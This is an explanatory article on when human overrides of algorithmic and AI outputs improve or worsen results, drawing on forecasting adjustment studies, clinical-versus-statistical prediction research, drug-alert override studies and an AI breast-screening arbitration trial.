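# When human corrections to AI outputs are worse than the outputs they correct

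## What an override is and when it makes a result worse

An override is a person's decision to replace a model's output or recommendation with a different one. For example, a sales planner raises a software forecast before the order goes out, a doctor prescribes a drug despite a computer warning, or a loan officer approves an applicant who would have been rejected on credit score alone. The model can be anything that computes an answer from data, from a two-variable equation to a large language model. Organisations usually keep the power to override so that people can catch the model's mistakes. People do catch some, but they also replace answers that were right. The German verb *verschlimmbessern* means to make something worse by trying to improve it, and In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* applies it to people who work with accurate decision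 aids.

An adjustment changes a number, such as a forecast or a credit line. A veto stops an output without supplying another, and a substitution puts another in its place. In a yes/no decision, a veto is also a substitution, because blocking a "yes" in effect decides "no". When there are more than two options, blocking one doesn't determine what replaces it. An editor who blocks a language model's draft reply must still write a reply or leave the customer waiting, and the delay is itself a drawback.

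An override is helpful if its result is better, by some stated measure, than the model's output would have been, and harmful if its result is worse by the same measure. The comparison is with the model alone, so a doctor may do better with a model than without one and still do worse than the model would have done. Scoring the doctor or the model requires a reference standard, which is a later or independent finding such as a biopsy result. Some decisions make that finding unavailable. If a defendant is jailed, for example, nobody can observe whether they would have missed a court date. When an override adjusts a number, the natural measure is distance from the true figure. If the forecast is 100 and sales turn out to be 120, raising the forecast to 110 or 135 helps, but raising it to 150 harms, even though the planner was right that the forecast was too low.

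### The four cases

When a reviewer can override a model's yes/no decision, there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are from an invented example in which a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of the 1,000 decisions.

| | Reviewer keeps the output | Reviewer overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (900) | Correct result: 830 | Error introduced: 70 |
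| Model wrong (100) | Error left in place: 70 | Error repaired: 30 |

The reviewer repaired 30 errors and could describe each one to a manager, but also made 70 correct outputs wrong. Correct results fell from 900 to 860, and accuracy from 90% to 86%. The net value of the overrides, errors repaired minus errors introduced, was minus 40.

Researchers have several names for these cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure people's use of AI advice, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Some experiments also record the person's answer before the advice appears, which shows whether the person was already right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes keeping a correct first answer against wrong advice from keeping a wrong first answer against correct advice, though both look like stubbornness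 to an observer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people accepted and rejected both correct and wrong AI advice. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI model. Three automotive experts set the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was correct exactly 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for an override rate of 30.5%. They were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

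The participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but too little for their overrides to help. Overriding at random would have brought them down to about 60%. They were ordinary car buyers (the researchers excluded dealers and appraisers), so the result may not apply to experts.

### The break-even rule

Suppose there are only two options and all errors are equally serious. Each override then either corrects a wrong output or replaces a right one with an error. If people override *W* wrong outputs and *R* right ones, the net benefit is *W* − *R*, so overriding helps overall only if the model was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

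How hard it is to reach 50% depends on how often the model errs. If a model has a 10% error rate, a reviewer who picked cases at random would find it wrong in 10% of them. To reach 50%, the reviewer must pick cases where errors are five times as common as average. The reviewer in the example reached 30%, three times the average, which took skill but still made the results worse. At a 2% error rate, errors in the chosen cases must be twenty-five times as common as average.

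Suppose a reviewer overrides 80% of a model's errors and only 10% of its correct outputs, whichever model they are reviewing. Most managers would call this person a good reviewer.

| Model's error rate | How much more common errors must be among overridden cases | Errors repaired per 1,000 cases | Errors introduced per 1,000 cases | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 times | 160 | 80 | +80 |
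| 10% | 5 times | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| 5% | 10 times | 40 | 95 | −55 |
| 2% | 25 times | 16 | 98 | −82 |

The same reviewer improves the first model's results but worsens those of the other three, because they make fewer errors for the reviewer to find and produce more correct outputs for the reviewer to wrongly change. Real reviewers will not perform this consistently across models, since a better model's remaining errors could be easier or harder for a person to see.

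Overrides improve accuracy only if the reviewer's override rate for wrong outputs, divided by the override rate for right outputs, exceeds the ratio of right to wrong outputs. For the car buyers that ratio was 75 to 25, so they needed to be more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice, but they were only 1.4 times as likely.

People whose overrides make results worse can therefore improve by choosing better when to override or by overriding less often. Mishra and colleagues observed the second. Some participants got only the AI's overall verdict, while others also got separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, each with an explanation. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%), even though it caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% against 43.8%). Its members agreed with the advice more often whether or not it was correct,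 and they scored higher because the advice was usually correct.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models these two quantities separately, using ideas from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. One is how well a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and the other is how willing the person is to accept advice at all. When the AI model was more accurate than the people, even people who were poor at judging its advice could do well by accepting most of its recommendations. In some conditions they outperformed an arrangement in which a second person settled every disagreement between the first person and the model.

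The number of overrides limits how much they can change accuracy, but doesn't show whether they raised or lowered it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of final accuracy possible at a given rate of acceptance. By the same reasoning, the reviewer who overrode 100 cases in 1,000 could have finished with anywhere from 80% accuracy, if every override replaced a correct output, to 100%, if the overrides corrected every error.

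### More than two options, and unequal costs

When there are several possible answers, a doctor may rightly reject the model's diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. Let *q* be the chance that the replacement is right when the model was wrong. Overriding then repairs *q* × *W* errors and still introduces *R*, so it reduces the total number of errors only if the model was wrong in more than 1/(1 + *q*) of the overridden cases. This threshold is one half, as before, if the person always finds the right answer, and two thirds if the person finds it half the time.

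People who rightly reject a wrong output can still have a low chance of giving the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence, in which people saw the model's two leading answers. When the model's suggestion was wrong, people who rejected it gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. At that rate, the model would have to be wrong in more than about 78% of the overridden cases for overriding to improve accuracy. The reviewer in the worked example would have fixed about nine of the 30 errors they spotted, while still introducing 70 errors.

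The threshold also depends on how harmful each error is. If *B* is the harm from the error that an override would repair and *C* is the harm from the error that it would introduce, then with two options, overriding reduces expected harm when the model is wrong in more than *C*/(*B* + *C*) of the overridden cases. (With several options, if all wrong answers to a case are equally harmful, *B* is multiplied by *q*.) For example, a model might read scans and answer "clear" or "recall". If missing a tumour is twenty times as bad as recalling a healthy patient, a radiologist who changes "clear" to "recall" needs to be right in more than one case in 21 (about 5%), while one who changes "recall" to "clear" needs to be right in more than 20 cases in 21 (about 95%).

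So the same error rate and the same reviewer can call for two very different thresholds, depending on the direction of the change. If all 100 overrides in the worked example had gone from "clear" to "recall", they would have found 30 tumours and caused 70 needless recalls. They would have cut accuracy by four points and still been well worth making. That conclusion depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless recall, and people disagree about that. If a miss is only twice as bad, the same overrides do net harm.

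### Why the less accurate party can still override well

The break-even rule concerns only the cases that the person chooses to override. A person's overall accuracy also covers all the other cases, so comparing it with the model's does not show whether the overrides make results worse.

A nurse who would be right in 70% of cases alone can still improve the results of a model that is right in 90%. If she overrides the model in 40 of 1,000 cases, each time because the patient told her something that is not in the record, and the model was wrong in 30 of those 40, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Her lower accuracy doesn't affect the other 960 cases because she kept the model's answers.

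The nurse has private information, meaning facts that the model does not have. Such facts may or may not predict the outcome. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who sees everything the algorithm receives, plus something else. This expert can predict worse than the algorithm, by handling the shared facts badly, and still know something that would improve the algorithm's predictions. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) looked for such knowledge by grouping cases that "look the same" to the algorithms and checking whether human judgement could separate them. The algorithms often beat the people on average, but human judgement could still improve the predictions on particular cases that the researchers could identify in advance. In an X-ray task, those cases made up nearly 30% of patients. Their method feeds human judgement into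 the prediction selectively, which is more careful than letting each expert overrule the algorithm at will.

A reviewer who is more accurate than the model overall can still make the result worse by overriding the wrong cases. Suppose the reviewer alone is right in 920 cases out of 1,000 and the model in 900. If the reviewer replaced the model's answer in every disagreement, accuracy would be 92%. But few people work that way. They accept the model's answer in most disagreements and override it where they feel surest. If the reviewer overrides 50 cases, and the model was right in 30 of those, accuracy drops from 90% to 89%, even if the reviewer is right in the other 20.

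### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were debating whether experts predict better than formulas long before there were AI systems to override. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies that compared the informal judgement of clinicians, counsellors and similar experts with a formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did as well as the experts or better in every one, though the experts often had extra information. In one of the studies, counsellors predicted the grades of college freshmen after reading their files and interviewing them. An equation using only an aptitude test score and the high school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

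Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* showed that even a crude formula can predict better than experts. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students correlated only .19 with the ratings that faculty later gave them, though this figure is rough because only 23 students had comparable committee ratings. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .48 with the faculty ratings. Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. He cited doctors who had coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

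The largest count came from a meta-analysis of 136 studies, which Grove and Meehl summarised in 1996. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, about equal to the experts in another 64, and clearly less accurate in 8. The experts' experience and training made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full account published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average.

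Meehl had also supplied the best-known argument for overriding. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should override the formula. Grove and Meehl deny that the example justifies overrides in general. Anyone can check whether a man is in a cast, and everyone agrees on how a cast limits his movements. When a parole board senses a change of heart in a prisoner, both the change and its connection with reoffending are uncertain.

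Grove and Meehl argue that an expert and a formula are equally accurate on the cases where they agree, so an expert who was right "more often than not" where they differ would be more accurate overall. The studies show that experts are not. Grove and Meehl concede that some disagreements are true broken-leg cases, in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In many others, the expert has only weighed the same facts less consistently, and the losses from these may outweigh the gains from the first kind. Experts might therefore do better by overriding the formula only on clear-cut facts, with a high threshold, but Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

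The studies mostly compared the accuracy of experts' predictions with that of a formula's predictions on the same cases. They did not test a person who sees the model's answer first and then decides whether to replace it. That person can leave most answers alone, while an expert predicting from scratch has to judge every case. But they may also accept errors without checking (automation bias) or reject good advice because a machine produced it (algorithm aversion).

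Later experiments do show participants the AI's answer. Alex Moehring of Purdue University describes one in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Hundreds of radiologists took part, and the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. Those who saw its predictions did no better on average than those who did not. They moved towards the AI's answer, but less than its accuracy warranted. They also treated their own reading as separate evidence, though much of it came from the same information the AI had used.

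## Adjustments to forecasts

Overrides of sales forecasts are among the easiest to score. The software produces a number, the planner changes it, and within weeks the company can compare both numbers with actual sales. Changing a forecast doesn't hide the outcome, whereas jailing a defendant hides what they would have done if released. However, a shop that runs out of stock can't see how much more it could have sold.

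Companies measure the effect of adjustments as forecast value added (FVA), which is the model's error minus the error of the adjusted forecast. A positive figure means the planner improved the forecast. *FVA Critique and Commentaries* (2024), a feature in the practitioners' journal *Foresight*, describes FVA as a way to evaluate each point at which people in sales, marketing, finance or operations contribute to a forecast. Companies usually express each error as a percentage, dividing the gap between forecast and sales by sales. The average over many forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

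In this invented example, a planner at a paint company adjusts the forecast for one product in two successive months.

| | Model's forecast | Planner's forecast | Sales | Model's error | Planner's error | FVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200 | 240 | 250 | 20% | 4% | +16 points |
| April | 210 | 240 | 200 | 5% | 20% | −15 points |
| Average | | | | 12.5% | 12% | +0.5 points |

In March the planner knew about a promotion that the software had no record of. In April she expected the extra demand to last, and it didn't. Her March adjustment greatly improved the forecast and her April adjustment did nearly as much harm, so a manager who saw only their average effect would think they made almost no difference.

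An adjustment in the right direction improves a forecast if it is less than twice the model's error. In March, any increase of less than 100 units would have helped. The break-even rule for yes/no decisions doesn't apply to numerical forecasts, because one large improvement can outweigh several small mistakes.

### Four supply-chain companies

In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin studied adjustments at four companies in Britain: a drug manufacturer, a food manufacturer, a maker of own-label cleaning products and a national retailer. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and watched the meetings at which managers approved changes. The drug company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of staff time.

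Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a working paper on the same companies, give the adjustment rates. The three manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer's planners, who had far more forecasts to get through, changed 8% of the weekly forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The retailer supplied more than four fifths of the data, so the overall rate was only 19%. (Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 article gives an average of 75%, which is close to the manufacturers' rate but cannot describe the whole set.)

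Many of the changes were tiny. Fildes and Goodwin suspected that forecasters sometimes made them to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people at review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early on, then get tired and accept the later ones unchanged.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies, all except the retailer. At the manufacturers, adjustments reduced the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by an average of 3.6 percentage points, but this average combines a large gain in accuracy from lowering forecasts with a large loss from raising them. The table gives the working paper's figures, which exclude the most extreme 2% of values.

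| | Adjustments | Model's MAPE | MAPE after adjustment | FVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | −10.5 points |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | +20.3 points |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | −32.8 points |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | +12.4 points |

Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments, the remaining ones would have improved MAPE by over 20 points instead of 3.6. The 20-point figure is an average over the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, up or down, the gain would have been about nine points, still more than twice what they achieved.

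Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) exaggerates the contrast between raising and lowering forecasts. If a company sells 100 units, the lowest possible forecast, zero, is 100% wrong, but a forecast of 400 is 300% wrong. A few excessive increases can therefore dominate the average more than excessive cuts can. The median error is less sensitive to extremes, and for the manufacturers' raised forecasts it fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%. For the retailer's raised forecasts, even the median doubled.

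The working paper's breakdown implies that about half of the manufacturers' upward adjustments brought the forecast closer to sales, compared with about 60% of their downward adjustments. At the retailer, at most about a third of the upward adjustments did so.

The main problem with the manufacturers' upward adjustments was that 34% were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales came in below the model's forecast when the planner had expected them to exceed it. These adjustments added an average of 44 points to the percentage error. Upward adjustments in the right direction added 8 points when they were too large and removed 16 when they were too small. Among downward adjustments, 28% were in the wrong direction, and almost half were in the right direction but too small, which always reduces the error.

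Fildes and colleagues tested whether planners who wrongly raised a forecast had only misjudged when a promotion would take effect. If so, they should have been right to raise the next month's forecast. But 43% of the increases that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction. The researchers concluded that planners were too optimistic about demand. Fildes and Goodwin add that some of this optimism may have come from colleagues in sales and marketing.

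Planners also tended to have better reasons for larger adjustments. The working paper splits adjustments at the median size for each company and direction. At the manufacturers, 55% of the smaller increases were in the right direction, compared with 74% of the larger ones. For cuts, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners make large changes only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. In the 2009 paper, larger adjustments tended to bring larger average improvements, and smaller ones often reduced accuracy. A small change can't do much damage, though, and its main drawback is the time spent on it.

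### What the retailer's planners were forecasting

The retailer's results looked so bad that Fildes and Goodwin asked what the planners were trying to do. Often the planners were choosing a stock level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than estimating the most likely sales. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. That adjustment will usually look harmful when measured against actual sales, even though it may be a sensible stocking decision.

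Fildes and Goodwin accept that MAPE was an unfair test of these planners, but they still criticise the practice. The planners called their figures forecasts, so other managers could mistake them for expected sales. No one had worked out how much extra stock was worth holding to avoid disappointing a customer.

Experienced forecasters at other companies also confuse forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) ran an experiment with 313 people in Australia and the Netherlands, over 85% of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when the service level (the target for how reliably a company has goods in stock) was high, although this target does not affect how much customers want to buy. The paper also cites a survey in which 63.9% of forecasters considered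 forecasting too low more costly than forecasting too high. Some of the upward bias in company forecasts may therefore be a deliberate allowance for unequal costs. Such an allowance leads to excess stock when the next system treats the forecast as unbiased and adds its own safety stock.

The software at the four companies was also weak. It mostly used simple formulas that extrapolate from past sales, and Fildes and colleagues describe its methods as far from best practice. They compared it with a naive forecast, which assumes that the next period's sales will equal the last one's. At the retailer, the naive forecast was more accurate than the software, so the planners had reason to distrust it. The naive forecast was also more accurate than the planners. Where they lowered a forecast, they cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but copying the previous week's sales would have cut it to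 24.5%. Those overrides helped, but the retailer could have gained more by replacing the software's forecasting model.

The manufacturers' planners did much better than the naive forecast when they lowered a forecast (an error of 26.6% against 41.4%) and about the same when they raised one. Their downward adjustments therefore did more than use recent sales to correct a bad formula.

### The reanalysis of six datasets

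In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) applied the same analysis to public data from six studies, covering about 147,000 forecasts. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. This is not the share of individual adjustments that helped, because a product counts as improved even if some of the changes to its forecast were harmful.

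Results varied widely across datasets. Citing an earlier version of the reanalysis, Fahimnia and colleagues report improvements in FVA ranging from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. These figures are probably also shares of products, though they don't specify. If so, adjustment helped with about one product in six in the first dataset and five in six in the second, and a particular company can learn little about its own planners from the average of "just over half".

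The reanalysis supported the effect of direction more strongly than the average effect. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically improved them, especially when they were large. *Light-touch forecasting*, which covers more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies, found that planners judged the size of cuts accurately but not the size of increases. It also found that they were good at choosing the direction, unlike the manufacturers' planners when they raised a forecast. If planners can judge the direction of an adjustment but not its size, a company can let them choose the direction and use a formula to set the size.

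Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence in the six datasets that planners effectively used private information, such as news of a promotion, which is the usual justification for adjusting forecasts. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly predictive of future sales. Some older studies are more favourable to adjustment. One, cited in Feddersen's *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), compared people who knew the industry with people who also knew the particular product, and found that only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate. Feddersen reads the case studies as showing that the effects of adjustment vary greatly and often amount to a small net improvement for many hours of work.

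A harmful adjustment can still contain useful information. A correction tested in the 2006 working paper used past data to estimate how much weight each company's adjustments deserved. If past increases had usually been twice as large as they should have been, for example, the correction would halve new ones. The researchers estimated the weights on about the first 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. In that later period, for forecasts the retailer's planners had raised, the model's error was 30.3% and the planners' was 47.7%. Correcting the planners' adjustments reduced the error to 27.4%, lower than that of the model alone.

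The correction lowered the average error of the manufacturers' raised forecasts from 42.5% to 32.9%, about the same as the error of the model's unadjusted forecasts. The forecasts they had lowered needed almost no correction. The 2025 reanalysis also found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts improved them. Such a correction may not keep working, because planners who know that a formula will halve their increases can double them.

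### Two experiments that measured profit

More accurate forecasts help a company mainly by improving its decisions about stock. Two field experiments at sellers of car parts measured profit directly and had opposite overall results.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose buyers could overrule a software tool. Each store has limited shelf space, and a single car model contains around 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the tool predicted demand for each item at each store and flagged poor sellers for removal. The buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the products on the shelf.

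The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and more than 30,000 products. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The loss came from mature and declining products. For new products whose sales were still growing, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, but such products were a small part of the range.

A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from, but buyers told the researchers that they often exchanged information with suppliers. Original manufacturers see which parts are starting to fail before independent shops do, because owners of cars under warranty get replacement parts from dealers, who buy them from the manufacturer. This private information does predict sales, but it loses its value once the part has its own sales record.

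*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes the later experiment, in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software.

The two experiments differed in what people could change. In the first, buyers could override the tool's final recommendation only by keeping a product that the tool would have removed. In the second, merchants could raise or lower one of the algorithm's inputs, and the software did the rest of the calculation. The second arrangement uses what merchants know about demand without requiring them to weigh it against everything else that affects stock. That may be why the merchants' changes helped, but neither experiment compared the two arrangements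 at the same company, so the difference in results could also come from the software, the merchants or the products.

In a web appendix to the later paper, Kesavan and colleagues calculate how much the merchants' knowledge had to be worth. Let *e* be the algorithm's error on a product (its forecast minus actual demand) and *a* the merchant's adjustment. The error after adjustment is *e* + *a*, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, is

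var(*e*) + var(*a*) + 2 cov(*e*, *a*).

The middle term, var(*a*), is never negative, so adjusting adds noise. The last term, the covariance, is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The spread of errors shrinks only if cov(*e*, *a*) is below −½ var(*a*). A merchant can know something useful and still fail to reduce the spread, by adjusting too much or by making too many changes unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes.

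These merchants passed the test, with adjustments that added about 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,768. They were distinguishing products the algorithm had overestimated from those it had underestimated, which the 2025 reanalysis found little evidence of planners doing elsewhere. Very little of the improvement came from correcting a constant tendency to forecast too high or too low, which a simple formula could have done.

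Here too, adjustments improved forecasts most for new products. They reduced the average squared error by about 60% for growth-stage products but hardly changed it for established ones. However, the sample contained only 521 growth-stage products, compared with 16,955 established products.

Even so, adjustments significantly increased profit on established products with high gross margins. Gross margin here is the previous year's unit sales times the profit per unit. Average accuracy did not reflect the increase in profit because it gives equal weight to products that earn almost nothing and products that earn a lot. Adjustments made forecasts significantly more accurate for high-margin products of all kinds and less accurate for low-margin products, though the loss for low-margin products was small enough to be due to chance.

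The tenth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 66% of the net profit from adjustments, and the top fifth for 97%. Adjustments reduced profit on products between the 10th and 40th percentiles of gross margin. The appendix's figures imply that adjusting only the top three tenths would have earned about 7% more than adjusting throughout the range, with far less work. However, the merchants overrode forecasts at similar rates for established high-margin products (about 82%) and established low-margin ones (79%).

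## Overrides of clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. Some systems check prescriptions against fixed rules and show an alert when a drug, dose or combination looks unsafe. Others are AI models trained on past cases to read scans, suggest diagnoses or recommend treatments. A diagnostic model gives an answer for every patient, and most of its answers may be right. A drug-safety alert appears only when a prescription breaks a rule, and in many hospitals most alerts turn out not to matter for the patient. An override rate that is sensible for alerts can therefore be harmful for a diagnostic model.

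### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug, that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the doctor had followed the alert, so researchers usually ask pharmacists or physicians to read the patient's record and judge whether the override was appropriate. These reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

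A very high override rate can come from poor alerts. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, checked 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Doctors overrode 355 of them (92.9%), and 340 of those overrides were justified. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) suited the patient's condition, because the rules did not account for individual circumstances.

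The same doctors were right about nearly all the alerts they overrode, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 that did suit the patient. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, this can happen because overriding becomes a habit after enough false alerts, and clinicians then overlook the true ones.

The Seoul figures probably make alerts look worse than they are in general, because Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode. The reviewers also agreed only modestly with one another about which alerts and responses were appropriate. Still, the study showed that computer logs can overstate how often doctors obey alerts. The logs listed 182 of the 382 alerts as obeyed, but in most of those cases the patient's record showed that the doctor had dropped the order and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.

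A German hospital had similar trouble even after tailoring its software and switching off most alert types. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, counted 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists checked 647 of them, mainly those the software classed as severe, and found that 535 were medically correct but only 105 (16% of those checked) were relevant to the patient. For example, the blood-pressure drugs candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium to dangerous levels, but the warning adds little if the patient's potassium is normal. The pharmacists also made 158 interventions that no alert had prompted, compared with 86 that alerts did prompt.

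*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78% of the alerts, but reviewers considered only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29%) appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary drop in kidney function. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the average rate among the others was 70%.

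Reviewers' standards affect these figures too. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, reviewers found 68% of 496 overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. In another outpatient study, also from 2009 to 2011, 12% of interaction overrides were judged appropriate, according to Poly and colleagues' table. Doctors are unlikely to have differed that much, so some of the gap probably comes from the choice of alerts and the criteria for an acceptable reason.

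Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review also looked for adverse drug events (injuries from a drug), and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. One covered six intensive care units, where pharmacists judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those ratings, found 16.5 definite or possible adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. However, the evidence that the drugs caused these events is weak. Only four of the 56 events were definitely due to the drug, and 36 were abnormal readings on a heart tracing. Serious harm also seems rare compared with the number of overrides. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (PSNet, 2017) summarises a review that identified seven adverse drug events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care.

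These studies compare bad overrides with good ones rather than comparing overriding with obeying, which can also cause problems. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe a particular antibiotic to patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others came off warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early, although the disruption led to no recorded harm.

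Alerts can be worth having even when doctors override most of them. Bell and colleagues found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. The benefit was less common in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in studies with weaker designs (50 of 56).

### Breast screening

Readers of mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, also see many false alarms. In the British screening programme, two people read each woman's images and separately decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, other readers arbitrate and make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall.

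Warren, Venton and colleagues (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026) replaced the second reader with an AI tool made by Google, where several of the authors work. They used the mammograms of 45,602 women whom two London centres had screened years earlier. The human arm combined both readers' original decisions, and the AI arm combined the first reader's decision with the AI's. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. These arbitration decisions affected nobody's care, and the researchers already knew which women had gone on to develop cancer.

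Arbitration in the AI arm raised specificity (the share of women without cancer who were not recalled) from 88.2% to 96.8%, but cut sensitivity (the share of women with cancer who were recalled) from 65.4% to 49.2%. The table converts these percentages to approximate numbers of women.

| | Before arbitration | After arbitration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arm: cancers recalled (of 723) | 403 | 347 | −56 |
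| Human arm: false recalls (of 44,879) | 3,900 | 1,570 | −2,330 |
| AI arm: cancers recalled (of 723) | 473 | 356 | −117 |
| AI arm: false recalls (of 44,879) | 5,300 | 1,440 | −3,860 |

Arbitration avoided about 33 false recalls for each cancer it lost in the AI arm, and about 42 in the human arm. However, the figures from before arbitration count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her. The 117 lost cancers therefore include some that only the human reader had flagged, so that total doesn't measure how well people overrode the AI.

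Warren and colleagues also report that the arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls and 93 of its correct recalls, avoiding about 25 false recalls for each cancer missed. These overrides were worthwhile unless missing a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

Some of the 93 "correct" recalls were right only by luck. The tool draws boxes around areas it flags as suspicious. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. Further tests might have found some of these cancers anyway, but an arbitrator who saw nothing wrong at the marked spot was correct about that spot. Excluding those 36 cases, the arbitrators avoided about 40 false recalls per cancer.

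The AI had marked at least one cancer correctly in the other 48 women, though in 20 of them it also boxed harmless areas. These false boxes may have distracted the arbitrators, since the 93 overruled cases averaged 1.27 each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Three quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could see and the AI did not analyse. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is less worrying, so the earlier mammograms may have misled the arbitrators in these cases.

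The lost cancers matter because the original clinic had missed most of them. Only 13 of the 93 were found at the original screening. Another 28 were interval cancers, which cause symptoms before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next screening round. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 73 more interval and next-round cancers than the human arm. Arbitration cut that lead to about ten, removing most of the chance the tool had offered to find cancers years earlier.

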